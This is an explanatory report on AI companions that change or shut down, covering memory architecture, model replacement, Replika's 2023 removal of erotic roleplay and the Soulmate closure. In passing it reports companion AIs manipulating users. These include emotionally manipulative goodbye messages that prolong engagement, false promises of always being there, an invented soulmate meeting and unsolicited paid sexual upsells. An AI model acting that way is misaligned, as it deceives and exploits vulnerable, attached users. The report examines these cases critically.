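# AI companions that change or disappear, and what they can honestly promise about lasting

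## What an AI companion is made of, and who can change it

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for a continuing personal relationship. Some companies, such as Replika and Character.AI, sell companions as their main product. Some users have instead made a companion out of a general assistant like ChatGPT. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

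Companions often produce assurances that they will be there. In The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025), a nursing student complains about a co-worker to "Leo", her boyfriend character in ChatGPT, and the reply includes "I'm here for you." On its website, Replika promises a companion "Always here to listen and talk", a slogan that Public Citizen quotes in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026). For that "always" to be literally true, a lot would have to stay the same, and the user controls very little of it.

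### The layers of a companion

An AI companion is technically and legally made up of several parts, each of which different people can change, even though it looks like one thing on the screen.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it | What the user notices when it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Produces the companion's words | The AI developer, sometimes a different firm from the one selling the companion | Another tone, humour or warmth under the same name |
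| Persona instructions | Set the name, character, manner and backstory | The provider, the user or both | The companion turns generic or acts out of character |
| Safety filters | Block or replace certain replies | The provider and the model's developer | Sudden refusals, stock warnings |
| Memory store | Feeds saved facts, summaries and old messages back to the model | The provider; users can often edit part of it | Shared history goes missing or comes back wrong |
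| Chat log | Lets the user scroll back through past messages | The provider, which sets how far back it goes; the user, who can often delete | Old conversations vanish, though the companion may act as before |
| App | Gives access, and often a voice and a face | The provider and the app stores | New look, missing features, an app that no longer opens |
| Servers | Run the model and hold the data | The provider or the cloud firm it rents from | Delays, errors, silence |
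| Company | Pays for the rest and sets policy | Owners, investors and, in a bankruptcy, creditors and a court | New prices, new terms, a new owner, closure |
| Law | Limits what a company may offer, and to whom | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Age checks, removed features, loss of access in one country |

A companion's persona is distinct from the model that runs it, and is mostly text. Each time the user sends a message, the service gives the model the persona instructions, some memories, the recent conversation and the new message, and the model writes what comes next. One model can therefore support many personas, as *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out. In an experiment in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), supplying the persona instructions on every turn prevented every measured failure of the persona in all 20 trials. Without the instructions,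 failures were possible but not certain. In another 20 sessions, a conversation already rich in the persona was enough to keep the character going, so a companion can evidently sound like itself for a while after its instructions are removed.

A companion's model may be controlled by a company the user has never dealt with. Replika combines its own language models with third-party ones and scripted dialogue, so a supplier's decision could change a user's companion. Replika suggests that users who find their companion different after an update chat and react consistently until it "should feel like itself once more." That can work only if user feedback affects the part of the system that changed.

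*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts on companions that had changed or ended, and found that people commonly separate the companion from the technology it runs on. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," wrote one user of that companion service. Others described generic replies, possibly caused by safety filters, as the stock chatbot interrupting their partner. This view is about half right, since persona text and chat logs can move between services. But much of a companion's manner comes from the model's weights (the numbers set in training), which users of a closed service cannot take with them.

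### How a companion remembers

Chatting with a companion does not normally change the model's weights. If the companion mentions something from Tuesday on Wednesday, it can do so because the service included that information in the model's input again.

It does so in the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Recall inside the window is good because the model can read the text directly. But conversations outgrow the window, and *DiaLong* (2026), a test of memory in long dialogues, describes anything that drops out as "immediately forgotten". Storychat, a character-chat app, offers a window of 8K on its free plan, 64K on its most expensive plan, and up to 1M for users who use up their allowance faster. If these figures are in tokens (word fragments), the usual unit, 8K is roughly 6,000 English words. A larger window helps only up to a point, because models also get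 worse at using the text in it as the text grows.

So services have a model periodically summarise older conversations, and later summarise the summaries. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the result "summarization drift", in which each pass drops details that came up rarely, until only a generic history remains. This seems particularly bad for a companion, since the things people most want a friend to remember, such as the name of a dead brother, may come up only once. In a test in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a single compression pass left 60% of the queried facts unrecoverable. The model reported that it didn't have them, but users can't count on that. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) ran ten memory systems through simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions and found that a fluent reply can hide that the memory no longer supplies the answer.

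Services also save individual facts, which the software selects. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory does not retain every detail of every conversation. The saved facts are separate from the chat log, so deleting a chat does not delete its memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Replika users can see only the past four months of chat, but the companion "retains everything it has learned since the beginning", according to Replika's *Is the chat history infinite?*. Users can't easily check that, because the app no longer shows the older conversations and part of the memory belongs to what Replika describes as a deeper system behind the visible list. Some "memories" are of things that never happened, because Replika users can type in a backstory, as Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* mentions.

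The remaining technique is retrieval. A second model, the embedding model, turns each old passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a new message arrives, the service looks for the closest matches and pastes them into the window. In a controlled study, *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026), a deliberately simple search found the passage it needed only about 60% of the time. A search can also return similar memories instead of the right one, and outdated memories can remain stored, so a companion might ask about a boyfriend the user has since left.

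### One fact through a model replacement

Suppose a user writes, "My father died in March. Please don't bring up Father's Day." In May the provider replaces the underlying model but leaves the persona and the memory store unchanged.

If the old model has already condensed the message to "User's father died in March", no later model can recover the request from the note. To find where such losses occur, Goyal and Ray wrote 48 artificial histories full of randomised facts, had two small open-weight models take notes on them, and then let each model answer questions from the other's notes. About 80% of the accuracy shortfall with notes came from the writing stage. The model Qwen scored 47% with its own notes and 34% with those of the other model, Llama, while Llama rose from 38% to 48% when it got Qwen's. A new model may thus answer more accurately from inherited notes than from its own. Facts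 stored in a fixed form (person, relation, value) survived the swap almost perfectly, but the form might not have a field for a request like "please don't bring it up".

Next the service has to find the note. If the provider upgrades the embedding model at the same time, the old and new number lists no longer match. In the study, converting the whole index raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, but converting half raised it by only 5. The mismatch caused no errors because both versions produced lists of the same length.

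Even if the note arrives complete, with the request included, the new model still has to act on it from the words alone. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that a replacement model cannot take over the internal representations its predecessor computed during a conversation, so it forms its own from the text. It might respect the request silently, or it might announce in June that it is respecting it, which would defeat the purpose.

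Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested how far a persona and a memory fix behaviour. They gave three models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same record of its past decisions. Every model declared full commitment to the workplace rules before being pressed to break them, in 5,760 runs. Replacing one model with another changed the decisions significantly in some cases and made no measurable difference in others. Workplace compliance is far from companionship, but companion providers rely on the assumption tested here, that a new model with the same persona and memories will be the same character.

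The swap can also do harm later, when the new model starts maintaining the notes. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing the model that maintains a memory made it lose facts it had kept, while systems that search stored text were hardly affected. Repair then depends on whether anyone kept the original conversation. Using the notes alone, Goyal and Ray never restored 90% of normal performance. With the full history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases and Llama in none, because Llama kept hitting its output limit. These tests used small models and scripted facts, so the percentages are a poor guide to how any commercial companion would perform, but the points at which a fact can get lost should be much the same.

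### Persistence, memory and availability

"Always here" can refer to a companion's persistence, memory or availability. Persistence means the companion continues to exist as recognisably the same character. Memory means it can draw on its shared past with the user. Availability means the user can reach it when they want to. Any one of these can fail without the other two failing.

Some users lost their AI companion when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, even though they could still open the app and their saved memories were still there. OpenAI had tried to build the old model's "warmth" into newer ones, but these did not communicate in the same way, according to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*.

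Users can reset the memory of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* warns that a reset permanently deletes all memories and that the user will start from scratch. The same model then answers in the same manner, but it has no record of the user.

A companion can become unavailable simply because a bank card expires. Poonsiriwong and colleagues count payment failures and lost devices among the events that cut people off from companions. In these cases, the character and its memories may be unchanged, but the user can't reach them.

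The distinction matters because the three depend on different layers. Persistence depends mainly on the model, the persona and the filters, while availability depends mainly on the app, the servers, the company and the law. A provider could do everything right on one of the three and still have no control over another.

### Why a companion's promise is not a report

A language model writes by producing one likely token after another, given the text so far. When a user asks a companion whether it will still be around next year, the model produces the answer the same way it would produce one about its favourite colour. Its training data contain many devoted partners, it has been instructed to play one, and devoted partners say "I'll always be here." The answer isn't based on the company's retirement schedule or finances unless someone has put that information into the context. Often the people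 in charge haven't yet decided how long to keep the companion running.

Other conversations produce the opposite claim. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, quotes a ChatGPT record that reads "I don't feel, I don't remember, and I don't care." Neither claim is evidence of what the provider will do.

Specific detail isn't a reliable sign of knowledge either. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) recounts how ChatGPT gave a woman named Micky Small a date, a time and a beach for meeting her soulmate. She dressed up and waited until after sunset, but nobody came. The law researcher Claire Boine told Scientific American that Replika sent her an "I miss you" two minutes after she downloaded it. That was too soon for the message to be true, whether a model or a scriptwriter wrote it.

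Such lines may also be good for business. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) describes a working paper, co-written by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, in which many companion apps answered a user's goodbye with emotionally manipulative messages. Users then stayed longer, sometimes with 14 times as much activity after the goodbye.

Assurances about the past have the same weakness. In one condition of their experiment, Kang and colleagues told the models that their infrastructure had just changed and that their identity, values and experience "remain unchanged." A companion with that statement in its instructions will probably tell a worried user that it is still the same, but it would only be repeating what it was given. A provider could also insert a real closing date, which the companion could pass on accurately. In both cases, the user would be relying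 on the company's word.

### Ambiguous loss and disenfranchised grief

Researchers studying what happens when a companion changes or disappears repeatedly draw on two older ideas from the study of grief. The family therapist Pauline Boss developed one of them, ambiguous loss, in the 1970s while working with the families of American soldiers missing in action. An ambiguous loss has no clear ending, and the one lost seems partly still present. In one form, the person is physically absent but remains present in the family's mind, as with a missing soldier. In the other, the person is physically present but the person the family knew seems gone, as with a parent who has advanced dementia. An altered companion resembles the second form, since it still answers to its name. Poonsiriwong and colleagues apply the concept to companions because a user may feel that the companion has died even though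 the app still opens.

Kenneth Doka, a gerontologist and grief counsellor, introduced the term "disenfranchised grief" in the 1980s for grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate, so that the mourner cannot show it openly or get support. His examples include mourning a former spouse, a secret lover or a pet. The term describes how other people respond to the mourner, so applying it to users of AI companions leaves open what kind of thing they have lost.

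## Replika, 2023: the companion stayed but its behaviour changed

In early February 2023, Replika companions around the world stopped playing along when users flirted or wrote sexual messages. Luka, the American company that runs Replika, had removed erotic roleplay without warning users. The app still opened, and each companion kept its name and face. Many users wrote about the change on Reddit as it happened, which makes this one of the best-documented cases of a companion that stayed available but, for many users, did not persist.

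### How Replika sold the relationship

Replika grew out of a chatbot that its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, built from the text messages of a close friend who had died, according to *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025), a study of a Reddit forum for Replika users. Luka released the app in 2017 and later changed its early slogan, "the AI app that becomes you", to "the AI companion who cares".

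By early 2023 Replika had about 2 million users, 250,000 of whom paid. Paying users could make their Replika a romantic partner for $69.99 a year, according to Tong's March 2023 Reuters report, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* Kuyda dates the romantic use to around 2018, when generated replies began to replace scripted ones. Luka considered limiting it at the time, but users said the romantic conversations helped with loneliness, she explains in The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*.

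People disagree about how far Luka sold sexual content. Kuyda told Reuters, "We never promised any adult content." She said users had found their own way to conversations that Replika "wasn't originally built for", and that the company had only briefly advertised "NSFW" (not safe for work) pictures. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model because they brought in subscriptions. Rocha sides with Rodichev, describing months of heavy advertising for erotic roleplay that made many existing users uncomfortable. In May 2023, Luka told the Italian regulator that it had put all adult content behind a paywall. That fits badly with Kuyda's account, because Luka would have had to know it offered this content in order to charge for it.

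### February and March 2023

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order on 2 February 2023 and announced it the next day. According to its later decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the main grounds were that Replika had no filter to check users' ages and that its replies were unsuitable for minors and vulnerable people. Guido Scorza, a member of the authority's board, had tested the app by posing as an 11-year-old and asking his Replika about sex. According to Rocha, the conversation continued until a pop-up invited him to pay to unlock romantic messages.

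The order required Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Luka complied by blocking the app and website there, so Italian users lost access to their companions.

Users elsewhere could still reach their companions, which now answered sexual messages with lines such as "let's change the subject". Some users reported that the new filter also interrupted affectionate, non-sexual messages. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker who had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, in the app, told Reuters that she had become "a shell of her former self". Sometimes he saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again, an experience close to what Boss meant by ambiguous loss. Butterworth also asked how he could tell anyone around him that he was grieving, which closely matches Doka's description of disenfranchised grief.

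Another user, Andrew McCarroll, said of his Replika, "The person I knew is gone." But many users on the forum Rocha studied thought their companion was still there and that the company was talking over it. They called the refusals "nanny messages", taught each other to recognise them, and advised against berating a Replika for something the filter had written. One user made an effort to reassure their Replika that it wasn't her fault.

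They were partly right, since the filter is a separate layer from the model. But when a Replika appeared to agree that it was being silenced, it was only producing a plausible reply to a user who had just suggested it.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that distress on Reddit became so severe that the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to their old Replika, including erotic roleplay. Kuyda said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Newer users did not get erotic roleplay.

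### Did the Italian order cause the removal?

Kuyda told Reuters that the removal had nothing to do with the Italian order or with investors. According to The Decoder, she also said that work on the filter had begun long before the ruling. But De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as Luka's response to the order, and Rocha writes that the company was "presumably" trying to avoid more trouble of the same kind.

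The timing suggests a link, and so does a letter Luka sent to the Garante on 31 March 2023, asking it to lift the order. In the letter, Luka listed the steps it had taken "with specific reference" to the order, including limiting sexual conversations to users active on 1 February, the day before the order. Luka thus presented the restriction to the regulator as a response to the order in the same month that its chief executive told the press there was no connection.

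This is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Luka wrote the letter a week after restoring the feature, so it describes the compromise in place by then and doesn't explain why Luka had removed the feature for everyone. A company that wants a ban lifted will also list anything it has done that might please the regulator, whatever the original reason. And the order covered only people in Italy, whom Luka had already shut out, so it did not require Luka to change anything for adults in other countries.

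Both accounts could be true if Luka had already planned a filter and the order made it hurry. A dated internal plan could settle the matter. Without one, it is likely but unproven that the Italian order contributed to the removal of erotic roleplay.

### How close users felt, and what they expected to mourn

The main research on the episode is by Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo, Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp and Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp. De Freitas also co-wrote the working paper on companions' manipulative goodbyes. Their paper on Replika, revised in 2025, contains two surveys of Replika users, an analysis of Reddit posts, and two experiments. Its central idea is identity discontinuity, a user's judgement that the companion is no longer the same one after a change. The idea comes from psychological research on how people decide whether someone is still the same person, in which changes in moral character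 or personality disrupt identity more than lost memories do. If people judge companions the same way, a Replika that remembered everything but had turned cold could still seem like a different companion.

For the first survey, the team recruited 101 Replika users on Reddit and asked them about eight relationships, from a stranger to a close family member. Participants rated how much they could count on each one and how satisfied they were with it, and chose a pair of overlapping circles to show how close they felt. On all three measures, they rated Replika above their close friend and every other relationship except the family member (p < .002 for each comparison). The paper's summary says "even their best human friend", but participants were asked about a close friend, not their best one. They were also an unusual group. They felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to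 apps and brands, and the researchers suggest that they may be more reclusive than average.

The second survey asked 120 users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale of expected mourning, Replika averaged 64 and a favourite brand 47 (d = 0.57). Cohen's d divides the gap between two averages by the spread in the answers; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Replika also scored above participants' favourite app, car, voice assistant and game character. Only a pet scored higher, at 75 (d = −0.45).

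The team also asked about disappointment, in case people were using the word "mourn" for ordinary annoyance. Replika and the favourite app both scored 75 (d = 0.02), so users expected to be equally disappointed about losing either one, but to mourn their Replika more. This is probably the most informative result in either survey, because it suggests that users were not just rating how much they liked a product. But they were predicting their feelings, and people can be wrong about how a loss would affect them. Kuyda had also helped to post the survey in Replika's official communities, where people who had left in anger were less likely to see it.

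### What users posted

De Freitas and colleagues studied reactions to the actual event by collecting every archived post from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in their name. They collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users and split the posts at 3 February. Two language models classified each post by tone and emotion.

Posts on the forums rose from about 93 a day to 374. Before the change, 24 posts a day were positive and 23 were negative. Afterwards, 60 were positive and 141 were negative (d = 1.16). Many of the "joyful" posts were jokes about Replika's odd new behaviour or tips for getting past the filter.

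The researchers then checked whether negative posts usually rise in February. Over the same weeks in 2022, the share of negative posts fell by one percentage point, whereas in 2023 it rose by 11 (d = 1.84). After an ordinary Replika update in June 2023, the share fell by four points (d = 1.87 for the difference). These effects are very large by the usual convention, but they compare days, not people. They show that February 2023 was a very unusual month on the forums, but they don't measure how badly any one user felt.

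Posts that mentioned mental health problems, in phrases such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, and their share of all posts rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. These counts suggest that the forums held many angry customers and a smaller group in serious distress. But a grieving user may well want a refund too, and many distressed posts would not contain any of the phrases counted.

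Two of the researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled as sad and found that only 65 expressed sadness. In 60, the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and 40 described having lost it completely. The gap between 60 and 40 fits Rocha's observation that some users were upset on behalf of a companion they believed was still there.

The people who posted were self-selected, since someone who hardly noticed the change had no reason to write about it, and 3,784 people is about 0.2% of the 2 million users that Replika claimed. The dividing date, 3 February, was also the day the Garante announced its order, so some of the fear and anger may have been about the Italian ban or about whether Replika would survive. The researchers found that the negative mood lasted "nearly a month", but their data end on 28 February, so it may have lasted much longer, and we can't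 tell from the posts whether the restoration in March helped.

### The experiments

The Reddit analysis has no control group of users whose Replikas stayed the same, so De Freitas and colleagues ran two experiments with imagined updates. In each, they randomly assigned users of various companion apps to read about an update and asked how they would feel. The analysis included 320 users in the first experiment and 302 in the second.

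| Imagined update | Expected mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Companion stays the same | 8 |
| Companion stays the same, and users may go back to the old version | 16 |
| Companion turns cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| Companion turns cold, but users may go back to the old version | 39 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| Companion stays the same | 14 |
| Companion understands language much better | 21 |
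| Companion talks with over 8,000 other users and is in love with over 600 of them | 40 |

The option to go back, which the team borrowed from Luka's restoration, reduced mourning for the cold companion by 12 points (d = 0.44). But people offered it still expected to mourn far more than people whose companion hadn't changed (d = 0.92). They were also far more likely to see the companion as a different one, scoring 70 on the discontinuity scale against 23 (d = 1.99). When nothing had changed, offering a way back increased mourning (d = 0.40). The researchers suspect that the offer made people wonder what the company had secretly altered.

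The second experiment suggests that making only improvements to companions won't avoid the problem. Users agreed that a companion with improved language skills was more capable, but their sense that it was no longer the same one rose from 18 to 46 (d = 1.18). They didn't expect to mourn the old one much, though (d = 0.36). The companion with 600 other lovers scored only somewhat higher for discontinuity, at 57 (d = 1.43), but users expected to mourn the old one much more (d = 1.01). So a companion can seem different without being greatly missed, and a change appears to hurt when it damages the relationship.

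Participants also rated how much they would devalue the companion after the update. In a statistical model of the first experiment, the sense of discontinuity accounted for 31 points of the cold update's effect on mourning and 37 points of its effect on devaluation. I trust these figures less than the simple comparisons because people answered all the questions on one page, so the model cannot show that the sense of discontinuity came before the mourning. The researchers also replaced the model they had registered in advance with a simpler one, partly because it gave larger coefficients.

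Neither half of this research shows on its own that the update damaged users' mental health. The posts concern a real event, but De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation because there is no control group. The experiments were controlled but did not study a real event, and their questions covered mourning, devaluation and discontinuity rather than mental health. Later writers sometimes confuse the two. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI systems, applies the phrase "first causal evidence" to the fivefold rise in mental health posts, although the posts cannot establish causation.

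Erotic roleplay was a paid feature, and its loss probably explains much of the anger on Reddit, but it can't easily explain all of the sadness. In the first experiment, 77% of participants had no subscription, most saw their companion as a friend, and the imagined update took away its warmth without mentioning sex. They still expected to mourn. Some free users of Replika also complained in 2023 that their companion's personality had changed.

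The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* describes a peer-reviewed study in which users of Replika's romantic mode recalled emotional breakdowns after an update. Some users almost certainly grieved, but it is unknown how many did or for how long.

### The case for the change, and the case against how Luka made it

Luka had good reasons to act. The Garante found that on the day of its order, Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who plainly said they were minors. Luka disputed part of this, saying its mobile app already had an age gate. But a child who got in could receive sexually explicit replies.

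Some adults didn't want the sexual messages either. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of user reviews, quotes one person whose Replika tried to sell them a $110 subscription for nude pictures before even greeting them. Others complained of uninvited advances or worried about minors using the roleplay feature. Kuyda argued more broadly that generative models had become too powerful for Luka to leave them unfiltered and still make the experience "really safe for everyone".

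These problems need different remedies. A companion that sends sexual messages only when asked would spare the adults who don't want them without taking anything away from those who do. Protecting children is harder, because the company has to know which users are children. Luka had not checked users' ages, which created the danger and also meant it could not reliably shut out minors while leaving adults alone.

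Even someone who thinks the removal was right can object to how Luka carried it out. *Alignment Is Not Enough* centres its criticism on the lack of notice. Users did not know why their companion had changed or whether the change would last, and many first learned of it when the companion rejected them. Kuyda's own account makes this harder to excuse, because if Luka had been working on the filter long before the Italian order, it had time to tell people. Even if the order forced the change at short notice, Luka could have explained it within a day or two.

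The best defence of Luka's silence is that a company shouldn't keep a known danger to children running for several weeks so that adults can say goodbye. That is a persuasive reason to remove the sexual content without warning, but it isn't a reason to omit a notice in the app on the day of the change, so that users would read about a new company rule before being turned down by someone they thought of as their wife.

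The restoration was better for existing users but did less to protect children. It applied to accounts opened before February 2023, when, according to the Garante, Luka had no working age check. The paywall presumably kept some minors out, but the date an account was opened is little evidence of its owner's age.

### What regulators decided, and Replika since

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met certain conditions, including an age gate at registration, a waiting period to stop rejected minors from entering another birth date, and a way for users to report inappropriate replies. Luka told the regulator that once it reopened in Italy, it would offer a free version and a paid version with romance but no sex. So a long-standing American user could get the old companion back, but an Italian with an equally old account could not.

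The Garante opened formal proceedings in February 2024, and Luka did not reply. In May 2025 the Garante's press release *AI* (2025) announced a €5 million fine. The authority had found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data, had no adequate privacy policy and did not verify users' ages. It also found the current age checks still deficient, ordered Luka to comply with the law, and opened a new investigation into how Luka trains its model.

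Those findings concern the protection of minors and personal data and do not address the users whose companions changed. The Garante's conditions do not require Luka to give notice before it changes a companion again. In the United States, a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission accused Replika of misleading claims and manipulative design.

Luka appealed against the Italian fine, and in May 2026 the Garante's website still listed the appeal as pending. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that a court in Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI on a single point of jurisdiction, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the rules. That may give Luka grounds for hope, because it had also objected to the Garante's jurisdiction. Luka said that its only European establishment was in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority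 in charge. The Garante rejected this because Luka had supplied no evidence, not even the name of the Dutch company.

Replika was still running in 2026, and people had continued to lose their companions to updates. *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) follows "Andrea", an autistic businesswoman who spent six months with a Replika named Xander and then lost him to a software update in 2025, this time without any order from a regulator.

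## Soulmate, 2023: a small app closes with about a week's notice

When Replika stopped responding to erotic messages in February 2023, some of its users moved to a smaller app called Soulmate, and some stayed there even after Replika brought the feature back. Soulmate had closed by the end of September. Its users knew beforehand that they would lose the app, the character and the shared history together, whereas Replika's users had argued over whether their companion was still there behind the filter.

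### The closing

Soulmate, owned by EvolveAI LLC, offered companions that could send messages and make voice calls. The app had only a few thousand active users at the end, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*, which draws on interviews by the news site Insider. In late September those users learned that the app would close in a week. The company had changed hands, and the closure was apparently for business reasons.

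*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's AI companions, including eight closures of a whole service. The researchers rated whether each company explained the change adequately in advance and whether it gave users any practical help. Soulmate did well on notice because it announced the closing about a week ahead. But the researchers didn't credit it with any practical help, which could have been an export tool, a way to move to another service, a refund, a farewell feature or a link to mental health support.

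Fortune (2024) nevertheless described the app as having "suddenly shut down", and both descriptions seem fair. A week is long enough to learn the date and say goodbye, but it is a short time to copy out months of conversation by hand, which is roughly what users had to do without an export tool. They could keep any text they managed to copy, their screenshots and a note of their settings, but not the model, the company's instructions for it, or any stored memories that the app didn't display. Some users commissioned portraits of their companions or posted memorials on Reddit, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention digital funerals.

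There is some evidence that practical help makes a difference. Do and colleagues measured the language of Reddit communities around 19 of their 30 events. When a company had offered no help, the odds that a post or comment expressed loneliness jumped about 49% more than when it had offered some. The plausible range is about 7% to 108%, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. Companies that build an export tool may also treat their users better in other ways, which would make the tool look more useful than it is.

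Events without notice didn't produce a clearly larger initial jump in distress, but depressive language tended to rise faster over the following two weeks. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached.

### Banks's study

Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine communication at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the closure online and realised she could question them while it was happening. She got ethics approval in about 24 hours and posted a request on the forum, according to Scientific American, and dozens of people responded.

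In *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Banks reports on 58 users who answered open-ended questions about the loss, what they had decided to do about it and how they were coping. They answered in the days before and after the app closed, so some could still talk to their companions while others had just lost them.

Banks analysed the answers inductively, developing her categories from what people wrote instead of choosing them beforehand. This suited a subject with very little earlier research. If she had asked people to rate their grief, she would have been assuming that grief was the right word for what they felt.

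Most participants described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically. Others called it a deletion, or even a murder by the developers. These words reflect different views of what happened and who was responsible. Some people lost more than one character. Syracuse University's *The Rise of AI Companionship* quotes a participant who wrote, "She is dead along with the family we created", and counted a dog as part of that family.

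A user whom Scientific American calls Mike said losing his companion, Anne, felt like losing the love of his life. He also said, "I hope she can come back." A few participants were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University.

Banks told Scientific American that the most distressed users knew their companion wasn't a real person. They said their feelings about the connection were real anyway. Someone can hold that view and still talk about a death, if they think a character or a relationship has died.

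*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises Banks's finding that users coped differently depending on whether they saw the companion as a person, an idea, data, a platform or a mere function. Users who thought the persona could move to another service could try to "reincarnate" it there, while those who thought it was bound to Soulmate were left to grieve an irrevocable death.

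Even a closing with a fixed date can cause ambiguous loss, Boss's term for a loss without a clear ending. If a user can rebuild the companion elsewhere but isn't sure whether the result is the same one, the ending is unclear.

The main weakness of Banks's study is that its participants were evidently unusually devoted users, as one would expect from a forum where people were already discussing the closing. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had spent an average of 16.8 hours a week with their companions, and one participant put the figure at 84 hours, or 12 a day. In a separate survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, which Scientific American describes, only 15% used one every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

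Banks also had no measurements from before the announcement. Many participants said they had started using the app after a loss or a period of isolation, or described themselves as introverted or autistic, so it is hard to separate the distress the closing caused from any loneliness they already felt. She did not follow participants over the long term either. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues, who reviewed 14 studies of attachment to AI companions and their loss, note that reports of severe distress in this field come largely from what users write and say, not from clinical diagnoses. Banks's paper is good evidence of what the closing meant to deeply attached users, but it doesn't show what share of Soulmate's users grieved or for how long.

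### Telling the companion about the closing

Banks found that users often worked with the companion itself to cope with the coming loss. One user Insider interviewed, who went by Hilary Coyote, cried all night when she heard the news. Her AI boyfriend, Allur, urged her to turn to other users on Reddit, and she then set up a support group on Zoom. When she asked Allur whether she should replicate it on another app, it told her not to. She held her own mourning ritual the day before the app closed.

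The model probably had no information about the closing except Coyote's messages, so Allur's "no" is poor evidence that it wanted anything. Given a different backstory or a more hopeful question, the same model might well have produced a plea for her to take it along.

The conversations were still worth something. Allur's advice to seek out other people was good, whatever produced it, and Coyote acted on it. Soulmate's users could also say what they wanted to say while their companions could still reply, a chance Replika's users didn't get before their companions changed.

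The risk is that a user treats a generated answer as a last wish. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues list a sense of responsibility as one feature of these users' attachment, and a person who feels responsible for a companion may find its refusal hard to overrule. Coyote may have been happier without a copy of Allur. But if she had wanted one, Allur's refusal would have been a bad reason to give it up, because the app could easily have generated the opposite answer.

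### Rebuilding a persona on another platform

Most of Banks's participants coped by recording their companion's persona so they could recreate it elsewhere. Soulmate users moved to apps such as Paradot, Chai and Kindroid.

Mike Hepp, a married man whose wife knew about his companion, Sam, asked Sam a series of questions when he learned of the closing. He later used the answers to create an imitation of Sam in Kindroid, where users write a backstory for their companion. In Hepp's backstory, a hurricane destroys the Soulmate developers' offices in Florida, and he goes looking for Sam and finds her inside Kindroid.

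*When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of Chinese users facing a later round of removals, describes the same kind of work in more detail. Users reformatted their chat histories for the new service and revised the prompts that defined the character. They asked the old companion to summarise its personality and their shared memories. After the move, they tested whether the new companion could recall what they had transferred.

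Asking a companion to describe itself is sensible because the model may have persona instructions and saved memories in its context that the user can't see, and a good answer can reveal some of them. But the model can't read its own weights, and it may invent details to fill gaps. If the user pastes those details into the new backstory, they become part of the character.

Months of conversation also rarely fit in a backstory field, so the user has to choose what to include, and the new companion starts with the version of the relationship that the user thought worth saving. Letting the companion search the full chat log would preserve more, if the new service accepts the log and the user managed to copy it.

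Anything that can be written down transfers best, such as the companion's name, its backstory, facts about the user and examples of how it talked. Users lose the old model, and usually the voice and face too. If a user describes Sam as "teasing but kind", the new model will still tease in its own way.

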